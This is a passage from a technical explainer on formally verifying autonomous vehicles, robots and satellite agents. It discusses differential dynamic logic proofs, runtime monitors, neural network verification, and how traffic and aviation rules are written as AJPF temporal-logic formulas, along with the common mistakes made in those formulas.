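The model contains hardly any decision-making. The controller picks accelerations at random, and the check rejects the dangerous ones. Dennis and colleagues noticed in 2013 that people who use these methods tend to replace complicated decisions with arbitrary choices. Prebet and colleagues benefit from doing this, because their proof covers every controller that passes the check, however it chooses its accelerations. But the proof would also cover a controller that stayed behind a parked van forever. The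 model has one lane and one other car, and it excludes starting positions from which a crash is unavoidable. On a real motorway, a driver cutting in from the next lane could suddenly create such a position.

### From a proof about motion to real driving software

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, tried to connect this type of proof to software that people use. One component of Autoware, an open-source driving platform, steers and accelerates the car to follow a planned series of waypoints. Ishii describes the car's motion with trigonometric functions, which make the properties difficult to prove in KeYmaera X, and the controller uses filters and past values that he did not try to define exactly. He therefore proved his results about a simpler model, adapted from earlier work on a ground robot. Some proof steps in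 that work relied on features that recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer have, so he had to prove the properties from scratch.

The safety property is that the car stays within a margin of the arc leading to its waypoint and, if it gets there, its speed is within the intended range. Readers used to ◇ could easily misread the progress property. In differential dynamic logic, ⟨α⟩φ means that some run of the program α reaches φ. Ishii's result is that the controller always has a way to reach the waypoint, which is weaker than every run reaching it.

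To test whether Autoware behaves like the model, Ishii recorded simulated drives around Shinjuku in Tokyo, then checked whether they met the proof's conditions. He divided the drives into over 2,600 overlapping stretches in a simple simulator and about 2,000 in a more realistic one. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the car met every condition and reached its waypoint in 83.9% of the stretches in the simple simulator and 77.3% in the realistic one. It never missed the waypoint when it met all the conditions, which is good evidence that the conditions are the right ones. In the remaining 16% and 23%, at least one condition failed, so the proof did not apply. Of the 163 routes, 7 in the simple simulator and 19 in the realistic one produced no record because planning or control failed.

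Ishii writes that few researchers have applied formal verification to the controller code of a practical driving system. Proofs about motion also seem to be uncommon. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found that 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving. They also found that 117 papers described the system as states and transitions, while only 12 used differential equations. Researchers may be choosing these methods because model checkers are easier to use, rather than because of where the dangers are.

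Ishii's result also takes the waypoints as given. If the planning software sends the car down a closed road, the controller can follow the waypoints perfectly and the proof still holds.

### Checking each path as the car drives

Matthias Althoff, Christian Pek and colleagues have developed a method that verifies planned paths on board the car. Before the car follows a path, its computer calculates everywhere that other road users could be over the next few seconds, assuming that they obey certain traffic rules and that there are limits on how sharply they can accelerate and turn. The car follows the path only if the path stays clear of all those places and can end in an emergency manoeuvre, such as stopping in lane, that the computer has also checked. If the next path fails the check, the car can still use the emergency manoeuvre from the previous path.

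This method, called online verification, deals with the traffic around the car instead of every situation an engineer might imagine beforehand. It also works whether a BDI agent or a neural network proposed the path. A proof about an agent has neither advantage. But online verification covers only the next few seconds of driving, and it cannot show in advance that the car will choose sensibly between two safe paths. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the computer will not calculate where the cyclist might go.

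Any check of this type also depends on the world behaving as the model assumes. Prebet and colleagues used their formula as a "shield", which removes dangerous options from a neural network's list before it picks one. Normally, such a shield is active only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In early experiments, their simulator differed so much from their model that the shield would have been inactive in most situations, so they had to relax the test for whether the surroundings matched the model. Ishii checked his recordings after the drives had finished. He thinks his monitor is light enough to run in a moving car, but leaves using it to prevent accidents to future work.

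### Verifying a neural network

Neural networks in vehicles recognise objects, predict what other drivers will do and, in some designs, choose the car's actions. To verify a network, engineers specify a region of possible inputs and prove that no input in it produces a forbidden output. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes several ways of doing this. Some tools turn the network and the requirement into logical and arithmetic constraints and search for a solution, which would be a counterexample. Others calculate a region that contains every output the network could produce from those inputs, and check that it includes no forbidden output. An annual competition compares the tools on shared problems.

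Verifying the network gives a result about the trained network itself, including all its numerical weights. Verifying the agent cannot give such a result when a network supplies the agent's percepts or replaces the agent.

Prebet and colleagues applied the approach to a network that drives the rear car in the single-lane problem. The network receives the positions and speeds of the nearby cars and chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. They used a tool to search for every situation in which a crash was still avoidable but the network chose an action that their formula forbids. If there had been none, the network would have been safe for journeys of any length. After 3.6 hours, the tool had found many. Prebet and colleagues also counted 538 crashes in the simulator's default traffic.

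This is impressive fault-finding. The network had learned to drive in that simulator, and some of its mistakes might never have appeared in ordinary testing. But the case was easy in one important respect, because the inputs were a short list of numbers with obvious meanings. According to the workshop report, current tools are limited in the size of the networks they can handle and the range of requirements they accept. A camera image consists of millions of numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. The report gives "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a property that is difficult even to define.

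Azaiez and colleagues surveyed 181 papers, and in 31 of them researchers applied formal methods to robots with machine-learned or similar components. The yearly number of such papers has been rising since 2018, but they found no more than six in any year.

### A crash with perfect information

The choice of layer matters in practice after a crash, because the car may have failed to detect the danger, or detected it and made a bad decision. It is hard to tell which from outside the vehicle. The simulated crashes that Prebet and colleagues found are useful here because the researchers knew exactly what information the network had received.

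In the illustrated crash, the network's car hits the car ahead, and braking could have prevented it. The simulator had supplied the correct positions and speeds, so the fault lay in the network's decision rather than in perception. If a BDI agent had made that decision, an engineer could have looked up which plan the agent chose and which condition was missing. With the network, the engineer has only the inputs, the output and a set of weights. The usual remedy would be to retrain the network and verify it again.

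While preparing the experiment, Prebet and colleagues found a different fault, outside both perception and decision. According to the written specification for the case study, the action "brake" always slows the car. In the simulator's default settings, "brake" instead lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" reduced the target to 15 and the car accelerated.

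If a rational agent had been in charge of that car, an engineer could have proved that it always chose to brake when it believed the gap was too short. The proof would have been correct and the beliefs might have been accurate, but the car would still have sped up towards the one in front. From the roadside, this crash would have looked the same as the one the network caused. Prebet and colleagues avoided the problem by training a new network with settings under which "brake" slows the car. Anyone who verifies an agent therefore needs a definition of every command that the control engineers have agreed to and that somebody has tested on the vehicle.

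### Vehicles without a separate agent

All the arguments for verifying the agent assume that there is one. Many driving systems are not built that way.

Ishii describes Autoware as having components for perception, planning, control and the vehicle itself. The perception component builds a picture of the surroundings, the planning component turns it into a path made of waypoints, and the control component follows the path. This looks similar to the layered design that the case for agent verification starts from, but Ishii describes no component that holds beliefs and goals and chooses between plans. The planning component both decides what to do and works out the path. To verify the decisions separately, developers would first have to move the decision-making out of the planner and into a separate program.

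In an end-to-end system, developers train one large network, or several together, to turn camera images into a path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla and the British company Wayve have both described their driving software as end-to-end. Such a system does not store an item such as "lane blocked" that an engineer could inspect. Developers can train the network to also output a description of the scene, but the path it produces need not depend on that description, so the description is not a belief in the sense that agent verification needs. Companies also publish little about how their systems work internally, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a particular car contains anything that could be verified in this way.

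The workshop report describes the choice between the two designs as a compromise. Explicit decision rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned systems usually scale better. A street contains more variety than a programmer can anticipate in a list of plans, and developers have good reasons to prefer a method that improves with more data. They are unlikely to give it up just to make a proof possible. Luckcuck and colleagues would keep learning out of the important decisions, but they have in mind industries such as nuclear power, where a regulator can require that.

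### A small verified agent beside a large unverified system

Researchers can also leave the unverified system as it is and add a verified agent that can overrule it. Benjumea and colleagues built an inspection robot this way in 2025. They call the design Safe-ROS, after the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of tools for connecting a robot's software components. The idea comes from nuclear plants, chemical works and oil installations, where a separate safety function monitors for one hazard and responds with a fixed action, such as closing a valve.

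Every speed command from the robot's navigation software passes through a small forwarding program. When the agent requests a stop, this program sends the wheels a speed of zero instead. The navigation software can be arbitrarily complex, because the argument that the robot will stop does not depend on how that software works.

The experiments showed that the robot needed the agent to keep the required distance from obstacles. In simulation, the navigation software often took the robot too close to walls and objects. Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the software's settings to keep the robot out of unsafe areas, but the agent still had to step in several times.

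The design requires two independent systems, ideally with different computers and sensors. In the prototype, the navigation software and the agent share one LiDAR and one computer. If the LiDAR fails to detect a glass door, the navigation software will drive the vehicle towards it and the agent will not intervene. A second LiDAR might well miss the door too, so independence requires a second sensor that detects obstacles in a different way.

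The five-centimetre threshold has to be justified at another layer. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers that distance in a tenth of a second. Whether it stops in time depends on how often the LiDAR scans, how quickly the messages arrive and how hard the wheels can brake. AJPF's check covers none of these, but a calculation like the one for the two cars could provide a suitable threshold.

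Even a guard this simple must decide when to let the robot move again, as well as when to stop it. Benjumea and colleagues write that normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive, but the model of the forwarding program that they verified contains no such rule. In the model, the program keeps sending zeros until it receives a message cancelling the stop, and the extract they print from the agent's Java code sends only the message to stop. The rest of their published code may handle this. If it doesn't, the robot will stop correctly but won't resume driving.

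Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that staying still is not always safe, because a robot might stop next to a hazard. They recommend their design for bounded, structured places with well-defined dangers, and they leave a guarantee about the complete system to later work. The problem is harder for a car, because stopping in the fast lane of a motorway could cause the accident that the guard is meant to prevent. The guard would have to detect whether the hard shoulder is clear and whether another car is close behind, which would require more percepts, more plans and reliance on more sensors.

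A guard grows with every rule that developers add. One that only prevents collisions can be small. If it also has to make the car give way at junctions, it must recognise junctions, determine who has priority and detect when the other car has gone. Eventually it becomes a second decision-making system that may conflict with the first, and somebody has to decide which one controls the car. The approach is therefore most convincing for a few serious hazards with a clear safe response. It can provide a verified minimum level of safety for a learned system, but it cannot show that the system's ordinary decisions are good.

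An engineer can choose which layer to verify by starting from the failure that matters most. If the concern is running into the car in front, a proof about motion will establish much more than a proof about beliefs. If the car might ignore a rule, or two plans might interfere with each other, an exhaustive search of the agent's choices is the better tool, provided the vehicle has an agent. If the car might mistake a pedestrian for a shadow, neither method will help, and the engineer needs to measure how often the perception software is wrong.

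Most vehicles can fail in all of these ways, so engineers will want several types of evidence, and the workshop report describes how to combine them as an open question. One problem it raises is whether different techniques, applied to different parts of a system, are verifying the same property. In the two-car example, "safe" means an inequality between stopping distances, while for the inspection robot it means that a program believes it has stopped. Anyone combining results like these first has to write down exactly what each one requires.

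## Writing the requirement as a formula

Before a model checker can verify an agent, an engineer has to turn an English requirement into a formula. The translation can easily change what the requirement allows, and the checker cannot detect this because it works only from the formula.

### AJPF's property language

AJPF evaluates formulas against the states of the running program. Dennis and colleagues define five basic statements, each true or false in a single state. The examples in the table are for the car behind the parked van.

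| Statement | True in a program state when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs | B lane_blocked |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals | G reach_destination |
| I f | f is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for achieving it | I find_other_route |
| A f | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it | A stop |
| P f | f is a percept that holds in the environment | P lane_blocked |

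The full notation also names the agent, which matters only when there are several. Some papers write D instead of A.

In each statement, f must be a single fact with no variables and no "and", "or" or "not" inside it. An engineer can write B clear(lane_2) but not B(some lane is clear). Engineers can freely combine the basic statements using ¬, ∧, ∨, ⇒ and temporal operators. The formula φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ becomes true at some moment and φ is true at every moment before that. U and a companion operator called "release" are enough to define □ and ◇. The language has no operator for "at the next moment".

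A new goal makes G true at once, but I becomes true only when the agent selects a plan for it. A percept can hold in the environment before the agent takes it in, so P can be true while B is still false. The definition of A is the easiest to misread, because A change_lane stays true after the car changes lane, until some other action changes the environment. The formula □(A change_lane ⇒ B next_lane_clear) therefore requires the agent to keep believing that the next lane is clear after the car has moved. If the checker returns a counterexample from that period, the agent may have done nothing wrong.

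These statements let engineers require that an agent try to do something without requiring that it succeed. One of Dennis and colleagues' examples is a rescue robot that finds trapped people:

□(B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free))

Whenever the robot believes it has found someone, it must, then or later, either believe that the person is free or intend to free them. *Verifying autonomous systems* treats a satellite the same way. Engineers can prove that if the satellite believes it has left its path, it will form an intention to return. They cannot prove that it always believes it is on its path, because gas venting from a broken fuel line can push it off.

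### Beliefs about danger

Dennis and colleagues replace □¬bad, a claim about the world, with □B¬bad, a claim about the agent's beliefs. The new formula means that the agent always believes bad is false, which is different from □¬B bad, meaning that the agent never believes bad is true.

In AJPF's language, nobody can write B¬bad, because "not" cannot go inside B. The programmer has to add a separate fact with its own name. For a car at a junction, the two facts might be `road_user` and `no_road_user`, which allow four combinations of belief:

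| The agent believes | ¬B road_user | B no_road_user |
|---|---|---|
| road_user | false | false |
| no_road_user | true | true |
| neither | true | false |
| both | false | true |

An agent that never looks at the junction stays in the "neither" row, so it satisfies □¬B road_user and violates □B no_road_user. The "both" row is possible because the checker treats the two names as unrelated. An agent could hold both beliefs if its program failed to delete an old one. Engineers can check for that separately with □¬(B road_user ∧ B no_road_user).

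No useful car could satisfy □B no_road_user for a whole journey, since it ought to notice any pedestrians. The belief matters when the car makes a choice, so the requirement should constrain the car's beliefs when it takes a particular action. Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, verified two kinds of formula for a GWENDOLEN agent at a road junction. One requires that when the agent enters, it does not believe a road user is in a particular square. Another, according to its English description, requires it to believe that there is a safe gap and no road user. An agent that drove in without looking would satisfy the first formula but not the second.

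### Encoding a rule about choices

Because AJPF cannot check the rule B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ directly, the programmer needs a stand-in fact such as `unsafe(change_lane)`. GWENDOLEN programs can contain rules for deriving such facts alongside their plans:

```
B unsafe(change_lane) :- ~B next_lane_clear;
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and `~` means "not". AJPF counts whatever follows from the agent's beliefs as believed, so the agent believes that a lane change is unsafe whenever it has no belief that the next lane is clear. Ignorance then counts as danger. The requirement becomes

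□(B unsafe(change_lane) ⇒ ¬I change_lane)

with a similar formula for every other choice that could be dangerous.

This formula would hold however badly the agent behaved, because `I change_lane` would never be true. The operator `I` applies only to goals, and `change_lane` is an action in the plans shown at the beginning. The right operator here is `ItD`, which Alves and colleagues list for an intention to perform an action.

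Even with ItD, a good agent might violate the formula. Suppose it has decided to change lanes and then a motorcycle appears. Until the agent reconsiders, it believes the change is unsafe but still intends to make it. Requiring only that the agent eventually drop the intention would give it time to react, but would also let it finish the lane change first. The engineer therefore needs another formula to cover the action itself.

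The encoding also reduces every prediction to yes or no. Fisher, Dennis and Webster want to verify that an agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options, but this requires probabilities, which they leave to future work.

### Three Rules of the Air

Regulators want an unmanned aircraft to be equivalent to one with a pilot. Equivalence is hard to define, so Fisher, Dennis and Webster suggest starting with the rules that pilots must already follow. Webster, Fisher and colleagues modelled a simple control system for an unmanned aircraft and used the Spin model checker to verify it against some of the Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air. They then wrote a more advanced version as a GWENDOLEN agent and verified it with AJPF. Other GWENDOLEN programs represented the aircraft's sensors, its navigation system and the air traffic controller. *Verifying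 autonomous systems* gives formulas for three of the rules.

**Aircraft approaching head-on.** If two aircraft are approaching head-on and might collide, each must turn right. The formula is

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

This formula keeps the link between the approaching aircraft and the direction, but drops the condition that there is a danger of collision. It also describes a direction where the rule requires a change of course, so an aircraft that was already turning right would satisfy it without responding. To restore the missing condition, somebody has to decide how close and how fast the other aircraft must be before there is a "danger of collision", because the rule as quoted in the article does not define it. The quoted rule also does not specify when the pilot should stop turning.

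**Turning near an aerodrome.** An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless the controller has told it otherwise. The formula is

□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right))

This formula keeps the exception, and ¬B is the right choice for it because a pilot who has not heard an instruction should follow the normal rule. But "turn left" has become "do not believe that the direction is right", which an agent with no belief about its direction would also satisfy. `toldOtherwise` also does not record what the controller told the aircraft to do, so after an instruction that permits one right turn, the agent could make several and still satisfy the formula.

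**Taxiing.** An aircraft must not taxi on certain parts of an aerodrome without permission. The formula is

□(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

This formula omits the location, which makes it stricter than the rule. It also treats permission as permanent. If the agent keeps the belief after parking, it can satisfy the formula on its next flight with the old clearance. Writing the formula raises the question of what a clearance covers and when it ends, which the rule, as quoted, leaves open.

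*Verifying autonomous systems* notes that verification can reveal inconsistencies between rules, but gives no example. The formulas for head-on aircraft and for turns near an aerodrome may be inconsistent. Suppose that the agent is turning left near an aerodrome, with no special instructions, when it detects an aircraft coming towards it. The head-on formula requires it to believe that its direction is right, and the aerodrome formula requires it not to. It can satisfy both only if it stops believing `changeHeading`. The article explains `changeHeading` as turning for navigation, so an emergency turn would not count. A human pilot would presumably avoid the collision without having this spelled out, but programmers have to make the agent delete that belief as soon as it starts to avoid the other aircraft.

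### A rule for road junctions

Under Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code, as Alves and colleagues quote it, drivers should watch out for other road users. A driver turning into a road should give way to pedestrians who have started to cross it, and no driver should cross or join a road until there is a safe gap.

Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, made an earlier attempt to formalise it. With the notation shortened, their formula is

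□(watch U (¬cross ∧ gap)) ⇒ ◇enter

where `cross` means that a road user is crossing and `gap` that there is a safe gap. Rule 170 mainly forbids things, but this formula forbids nothing. It requires the car to enter eventually, provided that it always keeps watching until the way is clear. A car that drove straight at a pedestrian would satisfy it, since entering the junction makes ◇enter true.

The 2021 paper replaces it with two formulas, one for entering and one for giving way:

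□((watch ∧ ¬cross ∧ gap) ⇒ ((gap ∧ ¬cross) U enter))

□((watch ∧ cross) ⇒ give_way)

These formulas keep the pedestrian's priority, the gap and the act of looking, but they turn the duty to look into a condition. If the car never looks, `watch` is never true and the car satisfies both formulas, whatever it does at the junction. The formula for entering also puts a requirement on other people. If a pedestrian steps into the road after the car has looked but before it has moved, the formula is false, even if the car waits.

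A formula closer to the rule would start from the dangerous action:

□(A enter ⇒ (B safe_gap ∧ B no_road_user))

Alves and colleagues describe essentially this in English for one of the formulas they checked on the agent. So their agent was tested against a better version of Rule 170 than the one in their formalisation.

All of these versions omit the size of the gap. Rule 170 calls for one "large enough for you to do so safely", which a human driver judges from experience. A programmer has to replace that judgement with a calculation based on the speed of the approaching traffic and the car's own acceleration. Alves and colleagues also found that the Highway Code uses different terms for similar ideas, so they used "safe gap" for any situation in which a driver should take extra care. This simplifies the logic but means the perception software has to determine more. They mention that the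 Law Commission's consultation on automated vehicles had raised the question of how to interpret such vague terms. They also found that Rules 175 and 176, both about traffic lights, overlap, and recommend combining them in a code for machines.

Translating the rules into temporal logic also loses the difference between "must" and "should", because both become □. The Highway Code uses "MUST" for legal requirements, as in Rule 171 on stop signs, while the quoted parts of Rule 170 use "should". A car that broke either formula would fail the check in the same way, although only breaking the "MUST" rule would directly be an offence.

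### Checking the junction rules at two levels

Alves and colleagues checked Rules 170, 171 and 172 with two tools. They first modelled the junction with timed automata, which are automata with clocks, and verified 18 formulas with UPPAAL. They then verified 12 formulas about the GWENDOLEN agent with AJPF.

Because the UPPAAL model contains the road users as well as the car, its formulas can describe what happens at the junction. One requires that whenever a road user is crossing, the car has not entered the junction. AJPF's beliefs cannot express this claim, which has the form □¬bad. The claim depends on real pedestrians behaving like the modelled ones, who can only be crossing or away from the junction.

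UPPAAL can also check timing. One formula requires the clock to read between 1 and 5 units whenever the car is waiting. Alves and colleagues chose such limits themselves, reasoning that a car has to look in two directions at a T-junction and three at a crossroads. Because they built the limits into the model, checking these formulas confirms that the model behaves as designed, but does not show that a real car would be quick enough.

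The AJPF checks were small, each covering 703 distinct states in 6 to 10 seconds, and the agent had no clock. Alves and colleagues used a table to match the parts of the automata with parts of the agent's program, but they did not prove that the program behaves like the automata. They acknowledge that the two stages are independent, which means that an error in the program could remain even if every UPPAAL check passed.

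Using both tools was still worthwhile, because each checks something the other leaves out. None of the 12 AJPF formulas requires the car to enter the junction, so an agent that looked, found a gap and then stayed where it was could satisfy them all. But one of the UPPAAL formulas requires the modelled car to enter once it has permission.

### Testing a formula

An implication is true whenever its condition is false. If the condition never becomes true during the check, the formula holds "vacuously", and the checker reports success without having tested anything. At least two of the 12 AJPF formulas seem to have this problem. As printed, one of them is

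(B sign ∧ B stopped) ⇒ □G enter_using_rules_170_171

with the names shortened. There is no □ in front, so AJPF evaluates the condition only in the program's first state. The agent adds the belief `stopped` after it has read a traffic sign, so in the first state the condition is false and the formula is true. Putting □ in front would make it fail, because the agent also believes that it has stopped when it reaches a give-way sign, where it adopts a different goal. Dennis and colleagues print their example about the rescue robot without the outer □ too, so this is evidently an easy slip to make.

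Engineers can find vacuous formulas by asking the checker to prove that the condition never occurs. For the inspection robot that has to stop near obstacles, they would check □¬B too_close. This proof should fail, and the counterexample will show how the agent comes to believe that it is too close. If it succeeds, the original formula is vacuous because the model of the robot's inputs never supplies `too_close`.

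An agent that is far too slow may still satisfy a formula containing "eventually", and the passing result won't reveal the problem. Before running the check, the engineer should describe the slowest behaviour that the formula allows and ask the person responsible for safety whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the engineer can use a model with clocks, or have another component send the agent a percept such as `stop_overdue` when a time limit expires. The formula can then require a response to that percept, but someone must separately test the component that measures the time.

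The opposite mistake is to require a response at the same moment as the trigger. The formula for head-on aircraft does this, because both beliefs have to be true in the same program state. An agent normally needs several steps to take in a percept, choose a plan and act, so whether it can satisfy the formula depends on how often the checker evaluates it during those steps. When a formula is too strict, the checker usually returns a short counterexample that ends just after the percept arrives. Engineers should look at the counterexample's last few states before they change the program. If the agent has not yet had a chance to choose a plan, they need to change the formula instead.

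Cases missing from the formulas are the hardest to find, because the checker's output doesn't show them. The AJPF junction formulas that mention a road user refer to only one square of the grid. Alves and colleagues tested the agent with three arrangements of road users, but they report AJPF results for only one, in which the other two road users stand where the car cannot go. An agent that ignored a road user in the square it was about to drive into could have passed these checks.

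One remedy is to list every combination of the facts in the formula and decide, from the English rule alone, whether each should be allowed. Four facts give only 16 combinations. Another remedy is to write a deliberately bad agent, such as one that enters the junction without looking, and check that it violates the formula. Both formulas for Rule 170 in the 2021 paper would fail this test.

Engineers should also test the formula on an example of correct driving, since a single example can reveal a mistake. Alves and colleagues' formula for Rule 172, on giving way, has "and" where it should have "if" to match the English description. As printed, it requires the car to be entering a junction at every moment, so any car that ever drove along an ordinary stretch of road would break it.

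### Deriving formulas from traffic law

People have formalised very little traffic law by hand. Alves and colleagues compared their work with five other projects and found that none covered more than three rules. One of those projects encoded an Australian overtaking rule in a defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic has operators for what someone must or may do, and "defeasible" means that one rule can override another. This makes the logic better suited to exceptions and conflicts than the formulas above, but AJPF cannot check it. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, by Schwammberger and Vaz Alves, uses a logic that can describe positions on the road, which ordinary temporal logic cannot do. The more recent *Mind the Gaps* also covers junctions.

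Parts of the process can be mechanical. In their earlier paper, Alves and colleagues defined a small grammar for junction rules and a procedure for turning each formula into plans for an agent. For Rule 170, under the last plan, the agent enters if it is at the junction, there is no road user and there is a safe gap. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* proposes deriving an agent from formal rules and then verifying it against the same rules. This saves work, but the argument is circular if the formula is wrong. If someone misreads "crossing" and leaves out cyclists, the agent will ignore cyclists, the requirement won't mention them, and the proof will still succeed. To avoid this, a second person should write the requirement from the English text without seeing the first version.

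A language model can also draft a formula from an English rule, but the draft can contain any of the errors described above. The model's measured error rate depends heavily on how testers decide whether a formula is correct. The formulas □¬p and ¬◇p mean the same thing, but testers who compare only the text would reject one if the other was the reference formula. Testing on a few sample journeys could accept a draft that differs from the reference only in a rare situation. The best test is to prove that the draft is logically equivalent to the reference, but people write the reference formulas, and the example of Rule 172 shows that those can be wrong too.

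Small error rates also compound across rules. If a translator had a 5% chance of getting each rule wrong, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 14 of the Highway Code's junction rules right would be 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so a person would still have to check each translation.

Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating formulas back into plain language so that people who don't read logic can compare them with what they wanted. This is a good idea if the translation is literal. The English descriptions that Alves and colleagues give for their formulas would not have exposed the missing □, because they describe the intended meaning. A literal translation would begin "If, when the program starts, the agent believes that it has stopped at a sign", and most readers would immediately see that something was wrong.

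## Checking the agent against every input

An engineer writes the requirement as a formula, then gives the model checker the agent's program and a list of the inputs the agent could receive. The model checker runs the program with every combination of those inputs. Dennis and colleagues did this for an agent that controls a satellite, and published enough of the code, inputs and results for a reader to follow the whole process.

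### A satellite with spare fuel lines

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes, and a ground station can contact it for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so the satellite has to make some decisions without help. In this study, several satellites form a line or a square, and each has an agent that must move it into position and hold it there. Each satellite has thrusters for three directions, x, y and z, and each thruster has two fuel lines. If one line bursts, the agent can switch the thruster to the other.

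A "continuous engine", rather than the agent, calculates each of the satellite's manoeuvres, and a "physical engine" carries it out by controlling the thrusters and valves. The abstraction engine connects both to the agent. For example, when the fuel pressure at thruster x drops below a threshold, the abstraction engine gives the agent the percept `broken(x)`.

The researchers had not written this code with verification in mind. Before verifying it, they tested it in simulation, where a program they called a "gremlin" caused hardware failures at chosen moments, and in a laboratory, where they pushed test satellites off course by hand. They ran the model checker only once they had a working system, so any faults it found were ones that testing had missed.

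### Reading a GWENDOLEN plan

This plan, shown here with added comments, moves the satellite to its place in the formation:

```
+!in_position(Pos) [achieve] :      // trigger
    {~B in_position(Pos),           // guard, first condition
     ~B have_plan(Pos, Plan)} <-    // guard, second condition
    query(get_close_to(Pos, P)),    // request a manoeuvre
    +have_plan(Pos, P),             // remember it
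    perf(execute(P)),               // carry it out
    *close_to(Pos),                 // wait for arrival
    +in_position(Pos);              // record success
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, the event that makes the agent consider the plan. The symbol `+` marks an addition, `-` a removal and `!` a goal, so this plan responds to a new goal of being in position. A plan that begins with `+broken(X)` responds to a new belief that a thruster is broken.

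The guard, in braces, lists the conditions on the agent's beliefs under which it can use the plan. Here, the agent must not believe that it is in position, and must not already have a manoeuvre for getting there. GWENDOLEN treats anything the agent cannot derive from its beliefs as not believed.

The rest is the body, a list of steps. The actions `query` and `perf` send requests to the abstraction engine, here to calculate a manoeuvre and then carry it out. The step `*close_to(Pos)` pauses the plan until the agent believes the satellite is close to its position. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, so programmers can write a single plan that works for every position in the formation.

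The label `[achieve]` keeps a goal in place until the agent believes it has achieved that goal. If a plan finishes before then, the agent picks another plan that applies, or the same one again. The alternative label, `[perform]`, removes the goal as soon as a plan for it finishes, whether or not the plan worked.

In each reasoning cycle, the interpreter executes one step and then takes in new percepts. Suppose the satellite belongs in the middle of a line. The agent starts with the goal `maintaining(middle)` and selects a plan that adds the goal `in_position(middle)`, which triggers the plan above. The agent requests a manoeuvre and waits. When the percept `get_close_to(middle, plan)` arrives, the interpreter replaces `P` with the manoeuvre's name, `plan`. Over the next cycles, the agent records that it has a manoeuvre, orders the satellite to carry it out, and waits again. When `close_to(middle)`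 arrives, the agent adds the belief that it is in position. It then returns to the earlier plan, tells the controller to hold the satellite there, and adds the belief `maintaining(middle)`.

Percepts arrive between steps, so the agent's situation can change halfway through a plan. If a fuel line bursts while the satellite is on its way, `+broken(x)` triggers a separate plan. Programmers can lock an intention so that several steps run without interference from other intentions, but they have to notice where this is needed.

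### Listing the percepts

All sensor information reaches the satellite's agent through the abstraction engine, which the researchers also programmed in a version of GWENDOLEN. The code uses a special symbol, `+Σ`, wherever it gives the agent a new percept, and `-Σ` wherever it takes one away. Finding every percept is therefore a matter of searching the code for these two symbols. One of the lines looks like this:

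```
+thruster(X,L1,L2,P,C,V) :
    {B thruster_bank_line(X,N,L), ~B broken(X), P < 1} <-
    +Σ(broken(X));
```

The thruster reports three pressures, a current and a voltage. If the output pressure, `P`, is below 1, the agent receives `broken(X)` and none of the numbers.

Dennis and colleagues found four types of percept in this code:

| Percept | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `close_to(Pos)` | The satellite is close to position `Pos` |
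| `get_close_to(Pos, P)` | `P` is a manoeuvre for reaching `Pos` |
| `broken(X)` | Thruster `X` is broken |
| `thruster_bank_line(X, B, L)` | Thruster `X` is using fuel line `L` in bank `B` |

A type can stand for many individual percepts. `Pos` has eight possible values, `X` has three and `L` has two. The continuous engine makes up the name of each manoeuvre, so `P` could be almost anything, but one placeholder is enough because the agent passes the name on without examining it. Even ignoring the bank, there are 25 individual percepts, and if each can be present or absent independently, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or more than 33 million. The researchers could not try them all, so they allowed only a few percepts in each check and listed those percepts beside the result.

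A short program replaces the rest of the satellite's software and chooses at random which of the allowed percepts to supply. Run normally, this would be a random test, but the checker, AJPF, treats each random choice as a branching point, following one outcome and then coming back to follow the other. If the allowed percepts are `close_to(middle)` and `get_close_to(middle, plan)`, AJPF tries supplying neither, each one alone, and both. It repeats this every time the agent acts.

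Some of these combinations make no sense, such as the agent learning that it is close to its position before the satellite has moved. Including them makes the model an over-approximation, but it can be hard to tell which combinations are impossible. In another example from the same paper, a cruise-control agent receives reports that the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could cause this.

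To limit the search, they assumed that reasoning takes no time, so the percepts change only when the agent acts. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a percept changes after the agent has checked a guard and before it acts. This probably matters little for a satellite, but a car's agent might check `next_lane_clear`, go through three more steps and then change lane. A checker set up the same way would never test the case in which a motorcycle appears during those steps. For a road vehicle, the percepts should be able to change in every reasoning cycle, although this will make the search much larger.

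The formation also has a leader, an agent that assigns positions to the satellites. It has no sensors, and its only inputs are messages. The researchers listed the possible messages by reading the other agents' code. They acknowledge that this does not cover corrupted messages or messages from an unknown agent.

### How the checker searches

To decide whether a formula holds, AJPF looks for an execution that breaks it. As an example, take the requirement that whenever the agent believes thruster x is broken, it believes then or later that the thruster is fixed:

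□(B broken(x) ⇒ ◇B fixed(x))

The checker starts by negating the formula:

◇(B broken(x) ∧ □¬B fixed(x))

In any execution that violates the requirement, the agent at some point believes the thruster is broken and never afterwards believes it is fixed.

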